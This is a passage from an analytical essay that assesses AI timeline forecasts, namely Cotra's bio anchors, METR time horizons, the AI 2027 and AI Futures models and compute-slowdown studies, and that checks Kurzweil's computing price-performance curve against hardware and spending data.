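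The three horizon anchors multiply the network's operations per second by the amount of experience it needs. That amount depends on what Cotra calls the effective horizon length, roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the system made it better or worse. This takes almost no time for a program that predicts the next word, but might take months for one that learns to run a research project. Cotra regarded the horizon length as her largest source of uncertainty, and moving from one of the three ranges to the next raises the requirement about 300-fold.

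Cotra projected three trends to estimate when someone could afford the training. She expected the price of computing to halve about every 2.5 years and better algorithms to halve the amount of computing needed every two to three years. After 2025, she expected spending on the largest training run to double every two years until it reached 1% of the biggest economy's output. Together, these trends increase effective compute, which is compute adjusted for algorithmic efficiency, about 2.5-fold a year. Her model gave an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050 to avoid implying too much precision.

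### Cotra's 2022 revision

Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, put the chance of transformative AI at 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050, with a median of about 2040. Her earlier estimate for 2036 was 15%. She calculated that raising it to 35% meant treating her new evidence and reasoning as three times likelier if transformative AI arrives by 2036 than if it doesn't.

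The requirement changed the most. Cotra had assumed that a transformative system would have to do nearly everything a remote worker can. By 2022 she thought automating most of AI research would be enough, because the resulting systems could speed up the development of the rest. *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* gives the example of a scientist-AI that is ten years of work away, which would take only one year if researchers had tools that made them ten times faster. Programming also gives quick feedback, so she put more weight on short horizons. Both changes are judgements about which abilities matter, much like those in bottom-up assessment.

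She also found that a dollar bought nearly ten times as much computing in 2020 as she had assumed. At fourfold growth a year, a tenfold error equals only 1.7 years of growth.

Cotra assumed that the amount of data a network needs grows as N^0.8, where N is its number of adjustable parameters. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that it should grow in proportion to N for the most efficient use of compute. Because Cotra had fixed the size of the network by comparison with the brain, the larger data requirement moved her forecast to a later date. One reader objected that discovering a more efficient way to train could hardly delay AI, since nobody had to use it. The objection is right about engineers who only want the best result for their money, and fails only if they need a network of the size Cotra specified.

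### Why the 2050 date now looks late

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander argues that most of Cotra's assumptions held up but that one, the rate of algorithmic progress, ruined the forecast. Using data from the research group Epoch AI compiled by John Crox, he reports that effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, while Cotra had forecast 3.6-fold. Physical compute for the largest training runs grew 3.6-fold a year, somewhat faster than she expected, partly because companies ran them for longer. Algorithms became three times as efficient each year, whereas she had assumed an improvement of about 30%.

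Cotra had said she spent the least time on algorithms. Her main source compared image-recognition programs from 2012 to 2019 and found a 44-fold improvement, about 1.7-fold a year. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, partly because researchers could not optimise directly for a task that no system had yet done. Alexander thinks the mistake was relying on an easy task, on which researchers had already made the simplest improvements.

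The table applies the crossing formula to each anchor, starting from GPT-3, an OpenAI language model trained in 2020 with about 10²³ operations. The calculation assumes constant growth, so the dates in the middle column are earlier than those from Cotra's full model, in which growth slows after 2025.

| Anchor | Reached at 3.6-fold growth a year | Reached at 10.7-fold growth a year |
|---|---|---|
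| Lifetime | 2029 | 2025 |
| Short horizon | 2036 | 2029 |
| Genome | 2038 | 2030 |
| Medium horizon | 2041 | 2031 |
| Long horizon | 2045 | 2034 |
| Evolution | 2052 | 2037 |

At the faster rate, a disagreement over whether training needs 10²⁸ or 10⁴¹ operations shifts the forecast by less than thirteen years. This is why the strange-looking anchors had so little effect. Alexander says that keeping only the most plausible anchor, a brain that plans over hours to days, would barely change the result. The faster rate also puts the lifetime anchor's date in the past. Transformative AI did not appear in 2025, so if the growth figures are right, that anchor was too low, and Cotra was right to give it little weight.

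Tom Davidson added AI's contribution to its own development in a 2023 version of the model and moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Crox reran Davidson's model with the newer growth figures and got 2030. Alexander counts this as a success for the model's structure, because 2030 is close to what many people in the field now expect. But nobody has built AGI yet, and agreement with current opinion is weak confirmation, especially when the same growth figures helped to shape that opinion.

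Alexander credits an early critic, the blogger nostalgebraist, with noticing that Cotra's apparently complicated model depended on one or two guessed numbers, and that its estimate of algorithmic progress relied on a single paper. Another early critic, the AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn, complained that Cotra used single values for the growth rates instead of ranges. Ranges would have given early dates a higher probability. Her model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median now common in the field.

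### Yudkowsky's objection to the anchors

Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach in a 2021 essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. He argued that nobody can infer how much computing an unknown method will need from the amount used by a brain or by evolution, because the method may use computing in an entirely different way. A new method can also change what is possible within two decades, as happened with aeroplanes, which nobody could build in 1900 but many people could by 1920.

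He expected any surprise to bring the date forward, because if current methods could not produce AGI until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones first. In passages reprinted in *Bio Anchors*, he ventured that the computing needed for training should lie between that of a human childhood, in which an intelligent system learns as much as it can from its experience, and that of evolution, which found good designs by chance. That range is so wide that it barely constrains the date.

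Holden Karnofsky, then a head of Open Philanthropy, defended the anchors as a way to bound the date without pinpointing it. In Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI*, he argues that if trends continue, developers will be able to afford even the most extreme requirements this century. This claim is more modest, but the upper bound isn't secure either. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor of Ajeya Cotra's* points out that the evolution anchor counts the computation in nervous systems but leaves out the computation needed to simulate an environment for creatures to evolve in, which is much more than storing text or running an Atari game requires.

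Alexander replies to Yudkowsky that, as of 2026, no new paradigm has disrupted the measurements. Larger training runs and better algorithms kept producing improvements at a fairly predictable rate. He grants that Yudkowsky was right to expect AI before 2050, though it was the existing method that sped up.

*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* disputes this. Earlier GPT models used about a hundred times as much training compute as their predecessors, but GPT-5 probably used less than ten times as much as GPT-4. Much of its improvement came from letting models reason longer before answering. The essay counts this as the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind, because it altered the relation between training compute and ability. A commenter replied that the gain was largely a one-off, since long reasoning soon costs more than hiring a person. Neither side had said in 2021 how large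 a change would count as a new paradigm, so it is hard to judge who was right.

The essay's argument about estimation is better. If someone multiplies five guesses, each off by a factor of two in a random direction, the errors partly cancel, and the result is typically off by a factor of 2^√5, which is less than five. The method works because each guess is roughly right. Averaging in a quantity that has nothing to do with the answer doesn't help. If an economist's growth forecast included a 10% chance of the Second Coming and a 10% chance that aliens share their technology, the two might cancel out, but the prime minister would have good reason to distrust the other 80%.

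Cotra's anchors are most useful for forecasting as a conditional claim. If training larger networks by familiar methods is enough to reach human-level intelligence, then the amount of compute matters, and several plausible requirements become attainable in the 2030s or sooner. The anchors cannot show that the condition holds, nor can they rule out a method that needs much less compute. A critic such as LeCun, who thinks the familiar methods will fail, has no reason to accept any of the dates.

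### METR's time horizon

Compute is an input, and everyone in this argument really wants to know about ability. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, offers a measure of ability with units that rise steadily. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, runs AI systems on the same tasks, and fits a curve to each system's successes and failures:

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

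Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is 50%, so h is the system's 50% time horizon. Setting p to 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of h × 4^(−1/β). If β is 1, a system with a 50% horizon of eight hours has an 80% horizon of two hours. These hours measure how long the task takes a person, so a system with an eight-hour horizon may finish an eight-hour task in minutes.

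METR's original study found that the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. With a revised set of tasks, in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put the doubling time at 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 60 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5, which came out nine months later, had one of 320 minutes. (A correction in March 2026 lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. At the 89-day rate, that is about a month of progress.)

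The date depends heavily on the choice of trend. Going from 320 minutes to a working month of 167 hours takes about five doublings. These would take fifteen months at 89 days each, giving a date of early 2027, or nearly three years at seven months each, giving late 2028.

METR said in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks, and it gave an early version of Claude Mythos Preview only a lower bound of 16 hours. Estimating the task length at which success drops to 50% requires a good number of failures. When a system completes most of the longest tasks in the set, that point lies beyond the data, and a few results either way can change the estimate greatly. Longer tasks would help, but adding them means paying skilled people to spend days or weeks on each one.

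A longer horizon also isn't the same as human-level intelligence, since METR's tasks are mostly the kind of checkable work where Karpathy saw the clearest gains. Forecasters still have to decide which capability they are predicting and what horizon it would require. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) took completing month-long tasks with 80% reliability as the point at which AI might start to speed up AI research substantially. With a doubling time of 170 days, that point was four years away.

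### Benchmarks and gaps in AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published in April 2025, describes AI progress step by step until machines take over AI research. Lifland explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's pace was close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when the group began writing. The forecast behind the scenario concerned a "superhuman coder", an AI that could do the programming work of a leading AI company faster and more cheaply than its best engineers.

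One of its methods, called benchmarks and gaps, combines trend extrapolation with bottom-up assessment. The forecasters first extrapolated scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering problems, to estimate when machines would match the best human experts on it. They then asked what a system with a top score would still lack. Their list included handling much longer tasks and larger bodies of code, working without ready-made feedback, coordinating several projects, and being cheap and fast enough. They estimated how long each gap would take to close, added the times to the benchmark date, and allowed for AI speeding up the research. They repeated the calculation many times with values drawn from their estimated ranges, which gave a spread of dates.

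This approach is better than treating a saturated benchmark as the end point. Its weakness is that the estimates for the gaps are judgements, like those of Khoja and Hiscott. Adding the estimates together also assumes that laboratories close the gaps one after another. Five gaps of six months each would take thirty months in sequence, but only six if researchers could work on all of them at once.

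The forecast's other method extended METR's time horizon until it was long enough for a superhuman coder. It gave substantial weight to superexponential growth, in which the doubling time itself shrinks, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. In June 2025 a blogger who writes as titotal criticised this curve at length. If the first doubling takes time T, n doublings take:

T + 0.9T + 0.81T + … = 10T × (1 − 0.9^n)

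The total never exceeds 10T, where T is the time the first doubling takes, however many doublings follow. If the first doubling takes six months, the horizon becomes infinite within five years. Ten doublings take 6.5T and twenty take 8.8T, so a system that started with a horizon a thousand times shorter would arrive only 2.3T later. The forecast date therefore depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve and little on how capable today's systems are. Titotal argued that this shape had little justification and fit past data poorly, and that a published graph of the forecast didn't match the model.

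Lifland acknowledged and corrected errors but defended superexponential growth as plausible. A person who can manage a one-year project can probably manage a two-year one, whereas going from one minute to two may need new skills. If a machine ever becomes as good as people at work of any length, its horizon has no finite value, so growth can't stay exponential at a steady rate forever. These are reasonable grounds for expecting the doubling time to shrink eventually, but they don't support the 10% figure or the claim that the shrinking has already begun.

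### How AI 2027 has done so far

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project graded its own scenario and found that progress on measurable quantities in 2025 had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule. The project had predicted 85% on the programming test SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, and the best system reached 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

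The grade for coding time horizons depends on the version of the forecast. Measured progress was 1.04 times as fast as a typical trajectory from the model but 0.66 times as fast as the curve in the faulty graph, so someone who had read only the graph would conclude that AI was well behind schedule.

AI Futures Project raised the overall figure to between 70% and 90% in its delayed second-quarter update of 2026. It had dropped some older predictions and changed how it graded others, so the rise doesn't show that AI sped up by that much. Kokotajlo uses these grades to adjust the scenario's dates. At 75% of the predicted pace, companies would automate coding in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028. This adjustment makes sense if the scenario has events in the right order. But a machine could meet the schedule for revenue and coding and still lack an ability, such as lasting memory, that neither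 measure captures well.

### The AI Futures forecasts

The same group has replaced the 2025 forecast with the AI Futures Model, whose main milestone is the "automated coder". AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In that update, Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his by a similar amount.

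The model originally used time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder would need. The group now regards this as a serious weakness, because nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. It has added two alternatives: company revenue and coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers.

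In a simplified version of the uplift method, the date depends on three numbers. Kokotajlo estimates that uplift is now 2, that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20, and that the excess over 1 doubles every five months. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂19, or about 4.2, doublings. That is about 21 months, which points to spring 2028.

The present uplift is hard to measure. A METR study found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, but METR thought this was too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In an internal survey in April 2026, Anthropic staff gave an average estimate of 4, which may well be too high. With Kokotajlo's other numbers unchanged, the milestone is 44 months away if the uplift is 1.04 and 13 months away if it is 4, a difference of about two and a half years.

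All three methods give similar dates, which makes Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But the same few people chose the inputs for each. They admit that they may have steered towards their existing views without realising it, and Lifland looked at results from the simple uplift model before settling his numbers. The agreement would be stronger evidence if separate groups had made the estimates. Sarma and colleagues recommend this kind of independent testing for compute-based models, by institutions unconnected to the organisations whose future the models predict.

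The group adjusts the model's output. In 2025, the model gave December 2028 for the superhuman coder, but Lifland's own median was 2030 because he expected the model to contain undiscovered mistakes. He now thinks 2030 looks closer to the truth. In the latest update, the group's medians moved slightly earlier. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, found the model's 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 too confident and lowered it to 60%. All these figures assume that AI advances as fast as technically feasible, with no government or company deliberately slowing it down.

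An automated coder falls short of Kurzweil's target. The group has a separate milestone for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is more demanding than Kurzweil's. In early 2026 Kokotajlo expected superintelligence about a year after full coding automation, and Lifland expected it about two years after. Kokotajlo's figures roughly agree with Kurzweil's date of 2029, but Kokotajlo's reasoning is quite different because it depends on AI systems doing much of the remaining research.

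Other people can build a model on similar ideas and get a later date. In February 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR published a note with a model that predicts 99% automation of AI research and development in about 2032. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes it as a simplified version of the AI Futures Model.

### What happens if compute slows down

A trend in ability may depend on a trend in spending. In 2022, Cotra gave transformative AI a 15% chance of arriving between 2036 and 2040, but only a 10% chance of arriving in the whole of the 2040s. She explained that companies could raise spending quickly from a low base, but not forever.

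Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate how much this would matter for METR's measure. They suppose that the time horizon Y depends on training compute C multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms A. Finding better algorithms takes experiments, which use compute E, and becomes harder as the easy improvements run out:

Y = F(AC)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

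The constant λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β (unrelated to the β in METR's curve) measures how much harder ideas become to find. If E grows exponentially, A eventually grows exponentially at λ/β times the rate of E. Slower growth in compute therefore limits the size of training runs and also slows the search for better algorithms. If training and experiments keep fixed shares of total compute, and Y rises as a fixed power of AC, the growth rate of the horizon is proportional to the growth rate of compute.

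The model uses OpenAI's own spending projections to 2030 to estimate future compute, and these imply slower growth from about 2028. As a result, the 50% horizon reaches one month in 2033 instead of 2029, when it would have done so on the old trend. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown. For example, if growth fell from two doublings a year to one in 2028, a milestone due in 2027 would be unaffected, but one still ten doublings away in 2028 would take ten years instead of five.

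Compute and time horizons both grew exponentially from 2019 to 2025, but this doesn't show that one drives the other, because many other things did too. Whitfill and colleagues tested the link by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share the same algorithms. Ten times as much training compute went with a horizon about 2.8 times as long, and a single slope fitted both families well. They don't consider this decisive, since it covers only two families and shows some levelling off at the top. If the levelling off is real, the delays grow, and even a one-week horizon at 50% reliability arrives seven years late instead of two.

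The assumption most open to dispute is that compute, not researchers' labour, limits the search for better algorithms. Adding human researchers to the model hardly changed the result, since halving compute growth then cut horizon growth by 45% instead of 50%. But that test covered only human labour, with staff numbers growing 1.6-fold a year. If AI systems could supply almost unlimited research labour, and good ideas could make up for fewer experiments, algorithms might improve rapidly with little extra hardware. The model excludes this possibility by assumption, while the AI Futures Model lets automation speed up research. This disagreement accounts for much of the gap between a forecast of 2028 and one in the 2030s, and there is little direct evidence on it.

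The size of the delay also depends on how much progress comes before 2028. Redwood Research's four years at 170 days per doubling amount to about 8.6 doublings. At METR's more recent 89 days, the same number of doublings would take a little over two years. The 80% horizon would then reach one month around autumn 2027, before the projected slowdown begins, and the seven-year delay to that milestone would disappear. This calculation uses a doubling time measured at 50% reliability and assumes it will last.

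## Whether computing has followed Kurzweil's curve

Kurzweil's fitted formula gives a figure for every year, so anyone can check it against hardware prices. For 2010 it gives a little over a trillion calculations per second for $1,000. AMD's Radeon HD 5870, a graphics processor (GPU) that went on sale in late 2009 for about $380, had a peak speed of 2.7 trillion. At that price, $1,000 bought about seven trillion calculations per second, about six times the formula's figure.

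GPUs draw video-game scenes by doing many simple calculations at once. AI companies later adopted them because neural networks rely on the same kind of calculation, so GPUs are the natural hardware for a 2023 test too. The formula gives about 1.1 × 10¹⁶ for 2023, and no chip came close to that figure.

| 2023 hardware and what is counted | Calculations per second per $1,000 | Times short of the formula |
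|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 (AI chip), 32-bit | 2.2 × 10¹² | 4,900 |
| Nvidia H100, 8-bit | 6.6 × 10¹³ | 160 |
| Nvidia H100, 8-bit, skipping zeros | 1.3 × 10¹⁴ | 80 |
| Nvidia RTX 4090 (gaming card), 32-bit | 5.2 × 10¹³ | 210 |
| AMD RX 7900 XTX (gaming card), 32-bit | 6.7 × 10¹³ | 160 |
| Nvidia RTX 4090, 8-bit | 4.1 × 10¹⁴ | 26 |

The speeds of the H100 and the price-performance of the AMD card come from Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023). Epoch AI puts the H100's 2023 price at $30,000 in later data on chip sales. The RTX 4090 had a list price of $1,600.

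Much of the spread comes from differences in numerical precision. A 32-bit number carries about seven significant digits, while an 8-bit number can take only 256 values. Neural networks often work well enough with 8-bit numbers, and recent chips have special circuits that multiply large grids of them quickly. Chipmakers also often quote a speed twice as high, which a chip reaches only if half the numbers in the network are zeros in a pattern that it can skip.

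In four of the six counts, the hardware falls short of Kurzweil's forecast by a factor of 80 to 210. A gaming card is the fairest comparison for a claim about what $1,000 buys, though, and on the most favorable count it falls short by a factor of 26. If Kurzweil's constant dollars are those of 2000, his $1,000 was worth nearly $1,800 in 2023, which cuts each shortfall in the table by a little over 40%.

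Other corrections go against Kurzweil. The speeds quoted are all peak speeds, and Epoch AI reports that training a network typically uses 20% to 70% of the peak. Memory can be a much worse limit. An H100 does nearly 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second but can fetch only 3.3 trillion bytes a second from its main memory. If it runs one copy of a large network that uses each stored number once per step, it spends nearly all its time waiting for data. Running many copies together helps, since the chip can use each number it fetches for all of them. But memory speed has doubled only about every four years, while calculation speed has doubled every 2.3 years, so the problem has been getting worse.

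### The discount for neural calculations

Kurzweil's figures from 2000 onwards assume that neural-network calculations are a hundred times cheaper than ordinary ones. The 8-bit rows in the table already reflect this discount, because they count neural-network operations on circuits built for them. Dividing the shortfall by a hundred would almost eliminate it, but would apply the discount twice.

If we apply the hundredfold discount once, ordinary calculations needed to reach only 1.1 × 10¹⁴ per $1,000 in 2023, and the AMD card reached more than half of that at 32-bit precision. On this reading, ordinary computing nearly kept to schedule, but most of the discount did not materialize. Epoch AI found that chips with 8-bit matrix circuits did about 13 times as many operations in that format as at 32 bits, and the H100 about 30 times as many. Buyers gained less than that because AI chips are expensive.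 Per dollar, the RTX 4090 provided about six times as many 8-bit operations as the AMD card provided 32-bit ones.

This reading conflicts with the earlier years. Kurzweil's formula is one smooth curve fitted to ordinary computers up to 2000. If it had switched that year to calculations a hundred times cheaper, the curve would jump a hundredfold, and it doesn't. The 2009 graphics card would also have been about 600 times ahead of schedule, a lead that had vanished by 2023.

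The discount can account for the level of computing in 2023 but not for its slow growth. Between the 2010 and 2023 tests, the formula's value rises more than 9,000-fold, while gaming cards improved about ninefold per dollar at 32-bit precision, or under 60-fold if the later card uses 8-bit numbers.

### The gap at the end of 2025

Epoch AI has since estimated how much computing the average dollar spent on AI chips bought in each quarter from 2023 to 2025. It measures computing in bit-operations, multiplying each operation by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. An 8-bit operation counts as eight bit-operations, so comparing the raw figures directly with Kurzweil's would overstate the chips' computing per dollar eightfold.

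In the last quarter of 2025, a dollar bought 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations per second. If eight bit-operations count as one 8-bit operation, $1,000 bought 1.75 × 10¹⁴ 8-bit operations per second. The formula gives 10¹⁷ for that date, about 570 times as much. By the same conversion, $1,000 bought 7 × 10¹³ in the first quarter of 2023, when the formula's figure was about 170 times as high, so the gap more than tripled in under three years. The chips that companies bought in early 2023 were seven years behind the formula, and those they bought in late 2025 were eight and a half years behind.

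A better chip or a count of lower-precision operations doesn't close this gap. Google's TPU v6e gives about 4.5 × 10¹⁴ 8-bit operations per $1,000, which is still short by a factor of 220. That figure uses Google's production cost, which excludes the margin an outside buyer would pay. Counting 4-bit operations instead of 8-bit would only halve the shortfall.

### Kurzweil's own figures from 2024

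Kurzweil's recent figures also fall short of his formula. In Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), a radio interview, he gave the latest point on his chart as 135 billion calculations per second per constant dollar. That is 1.35 × 10¹⁴ for $1,000, about 80 times below the formula's value for 2023. His 2024 book reports an 11,200-fold gain since 2005, about one-twentieth of the roughly 220,000-fold gain the formula implies between 2005 and 2023.

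He nevertheless said in the interview that computing was "right on that track". He can say so because he now describes the track as "an absolutely straight line on a logarithmic graph". Such a line means a constant doubling time, whereas the doubling time in the 2005 formula gets shorter. His figures rise from 0.000007 calculations per second per dollar in 1939 to 135 billion, or about 54 doublings. If the last figure is for 2023, where the book's chart ends, each doubling took about nineteen months on average.

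The hardware milestone for 2029 has also become easier to meet. Kurzweil told Science Friday that human ability needed "about a trillion calculations per second". If he meant a trillion per dollar, the unit of his chart, that is 10¹⁵ calculations per second for $1,000. The 2005 appendix set a figure ten times as high for 2023, and his old formula gives one more than a thousand times as high for 2029.

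Computing will probably reach the new milestone on time. Going from 135 billion to a trillion takes 2.9 doublings, which at 2.1 years each would take six years, until 2029. Computing may already be closer than that. In a talk transcribed by The Singju Post, Kurzweil credited a new Nvidia chip with half a trillion. That figure looks high if he meant the GB200, since Epoch AI's data imply about 130 billion 8-bit operations per dollar for that chip. Counting 4-bit operations and assuming that the chip can skip half of them gives half a trillion.

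### How fast price-performance has grown

Measurements by people other than Kurzweil show when computing stopped following his curve. The economist Nordhaus (2001) found in *The Progress of Computing* that performance grew by an average of about 55% a year between 1940 and 2001. AI Impacts (2017) put the rate over the previous quarter century at tenfold every four years, but found that GPUs were then taking 10 to 16 years to improve tenfold. The table converts these rates and Epoch AI's into doubling times, and compares them with the formula's average over roughly the same years.

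| Measurement | Years | Measured doubling time | Formula's doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus, all computers | 1940–2001 | 19 months | 20 months |
| AI Impacts, long-run trend | about 1992–2017 | 14 months | 14 months |
| AI Impacts, GPUs | about 2007–2017 | 3 to 5 years | 12 months |
| Epoch AI, AI chips at 32-bit precision | 2010–2023 | 25 months | 12 months |
| Epoch AI, AI chips sold, in bit-operations | 2023–2025 | 20 months | 11 months |

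The formula describes the second half of the twentieth century very well. After that, the formula's doubling time keeps shrinking, while the measured doubling time lengthened and then shortened again to about its post-war average. The measured rates since 2007 depend on which chips one includes and at what precision, but all are far slower than the formula's.

Nordhaus also found that computing improved only about tenfold in the whole century before the Second World War, and that the rate of growth then rose sharply around the war. Kurzweil's formula has computing improve 6,000-fold between 1900 and 1940 alone. If Nordhaus is right, progress in computing accelerated once, when electronic machines arrived, and Kurzweil's smooth curve presents that one large change as a continuing acceleration.

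Epoch AI reports that chip price-performance grew by only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. That doubling is close to the formula's pace, but progress jumps whenever a new generation takes over, and one jump doesn't show that the average rate has changed. Nvidia's GB300 of 2025 gives about 37 times as much performance per dollar as its P100 of 2016, or one doubling every 1.7 years, the same as Epoch's average for 2023 to 2025.

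### What slower growth does to the dates

Kurzweil's claim that underestimating the brain's computing capacity would delay his forecast by only a few years depends on the doubling time. A hundredfold underestimate takes 6.6 doublings to make up. The delay is under seven years at one doubling a year, eleven years at 1.7 years per doubling, and fourteen at 2.1.

Under Kurzweil's formula, his full range of estimates for the brain's computing capacity gives a range of dates about fifteen years wide. With a doubling time of 1.7 years, the range widens to 28 years. With 2.1 years it widens to 35, longer than the 30 years between his 1999 forecast and 2029. At these slower rates, such a wide range of estimates no longer gives a fairly precise date.

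At the end of 2025, the AI chip performance that $1,000 could buy was 5.8 doublings short of 10¹⁶ 8-bit operations per second. At Epoch AI's average rate, those doublings would take ten years, so the milestone Kurzweil expected in 2023 would come around the end of 2035. Epoch's 90% range for the doubling time, from 1.4 to 2.3 years, gives a date between 2034 and 2039.

Computing has missed Kurzweil's curve badly, but the miss does little to weaken his 2029 forecast. At late-2025 prices, 10¹⁶ operations per second cost about $57,000, which any laboratory can afford. Meeting even his highest estimate of the requirement, 10¹⁹, cost $57 million, which a large technology company can easily afford. Hardware costs would prevent a human-level machine in 2029 only if the requirement were far above his estimates, or if training the machine took vastly more computing than running it.

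### Cheaper chips and bigger budgets

Kurzweil's forecast for supercomputers, whose owners can spend more, came closer than his forecast for $1,000 machines. He expected supercomputers to reach 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second by 2010. China's Tianhe-1A, the fastest machine in the November 2010 TOP500 ranking, reached 2.6 × 10¹⁵, about an eighth of the target. Tianhe-2 passed the target in June 2013 with 3.4 × 10¹⁶. The essay also repeated a projection that IBM's Blue Gene would reach 10¹⁵ by 2005, but no supercomputer reached that speed until 2008. Both targets were met three years late, which is a respectable record, especially since the ranking uses 64-bit arithmetic, which is much more demanding than the neural calculations Kurzweil had in mind.

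Spending has done even more for AI. According to Epoch AI's data, buyers spent $3.8 billion on AI chips in the first quarter of 2023 and $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025, after inflation. That is a 16-fold rise, while the performance that each dollar bought rose 2.5-fold. Multiplying the two, buyers got 40 times as much computing. Expressed as yearly rates:

2.7-fold from spending × 1.4-fold from price-performance = 3.8-fold a year

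Over the same period, Kurzweil's formula rises about 8.4-fold. The computing AI companies acquired grew much faster than his curve, but the computing a dollar bought grew much more slowly. Someone who looks only at the total computing acquired could easily conclude that the curve had held.

These totals include chips for both training and running AI systems, but the split looks similar for the largest training runs. According to Scott Alexander's retrospective, the compute used in those runs grew 3.6-fold a year. If price-performance contributed 1.5-fold, the remaining 2.4-fold came from larger budgets, longer runs and fuller use of the chips. Epoch AI also attributes most of the growth to investment and a modest share to better hardware. For example, Google used 6,144 chips to train PaLM, its 2022 language model, whereas earlier researchers had used only a few.

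Growth that depends on rising spending will run out sooner than growth that depends on falling prices. If purchases of $60 billion a quarter, or $240 billion a year, kept growing 2.7-fold annually, within five years they would exceed the current annual output of the United States, about $30 trillion. Well before then, companies will have to rely on cheaper computing or better algorithms, which is why the slowdown Whitfill and colleagues describe matters so much.

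The spending boom also gives us a rough test of Kurzweil's feedback equations, in which the growth rate of price-performance is proportional to total spending on computation. If spending rises 16-fold, price-performance should grow 16 times as fast. Its growth has not sped up by anything close to that so far, though AI chips are only part of total spending and new factories take years to build.

### How far to trust a twenty-year trend

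Kurzweil gave a curve without error bars. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) used the historical costs of 66 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, polystyrene and beer, to estimate how wide such error bars should be. They kept the 53 technologies whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount.

They treat the logarithm of a technology's cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

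y_t = y_(t−1) + μ + n_t

Here μ is the drift, the average yearly change, and n_t is a random shock with standard deviation K. Each year starts from wherever the previous one ended, so a bad year leaves the technology permanently behind. Drawing a straight line through past data assumes that costs return to the line after a bad year. Kurzweil assumes something similar about the economy in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, where he says it "snaps back" after a recession to where it would otherwise have been. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk predicted costs better than the straight line on average, especially over short periods.

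They tested it by hindcasting, which means forecasting the past from data that existed at the time. For each technology they picked a year, estimated the drift from the five most recent yearly changes, and forecast the cost in each later year, up to twenty years ahead. They then moved to the next year and repeated the process, making 6,391 forecasts in all. In the simplest version of the model, if m is the number of yearly changes used and K is known, the average squared error after τ years is:

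K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from accumulated shocks, and the second from misestimating the drift, an error that repeats every year. For a twenty-year forecast based on only five yearly changes, the value in the brackets is 20 + 80, or 100, so the drift error accounts for four-fifths of it. A longer record of 37 changes lowers the value to 31, but even a perfect estimate of the drift would leave the 20 from shocks.

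Actual squared errors were about twice what this version predicted, because good and bad years tend to come in runs. Farmer and Lafond corrected for this by letting 63% of each year's shock carry over into the next. The corrected model matched the size of the errors well for nearly all forecast lengths up to twenty years. Over periods longer than eleven years, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast, although they had less data for periods that long.

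Applied to two of their computing series, the corrected model gives very wide bands. The cost of a transistor fell by a factor of e^0.50, about 1.65, in a typical year. Over twenty years, that rate gives a 22,000-fold improvement, with a 95% band from about 600-fold to 800,000-fold, an error of 37-fold in either direction. For DRAM, the main kind of computer memory, the error could be 320-fold. Errors of this size would make a forecast about seven years early or late for transistors and thirteen for DRAM. Across the 53 technologies, those that improved faster also had larger shocks, so computing is not unusually predictable.

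By this standard, the size of Kurzweil's miss wasn't remarkable. By his own count, growth from 2005 to 2023 fell short of the formula by a factor of 20, which is within the factor of 29 that the transistor band allows over eighteen years. But he could have avoided most of the error by leaving out the acceleration. If he had held growth constant at the formula's rate for 2000, he would have forecast a 31,000-fold gain, less than three times the 11,200-fold gain he later reported.

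The study also offers Kurzweil some support. Trends in the historical data occasionally broke, but the breaks were too small and rare to make extrapolation useless. Farmer and Lafond contrast this with expert forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power, which were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. They still recommend using expert forecasts and extrapolation together. They also cite research that found that computers improved faster than exponentially over very long periods.

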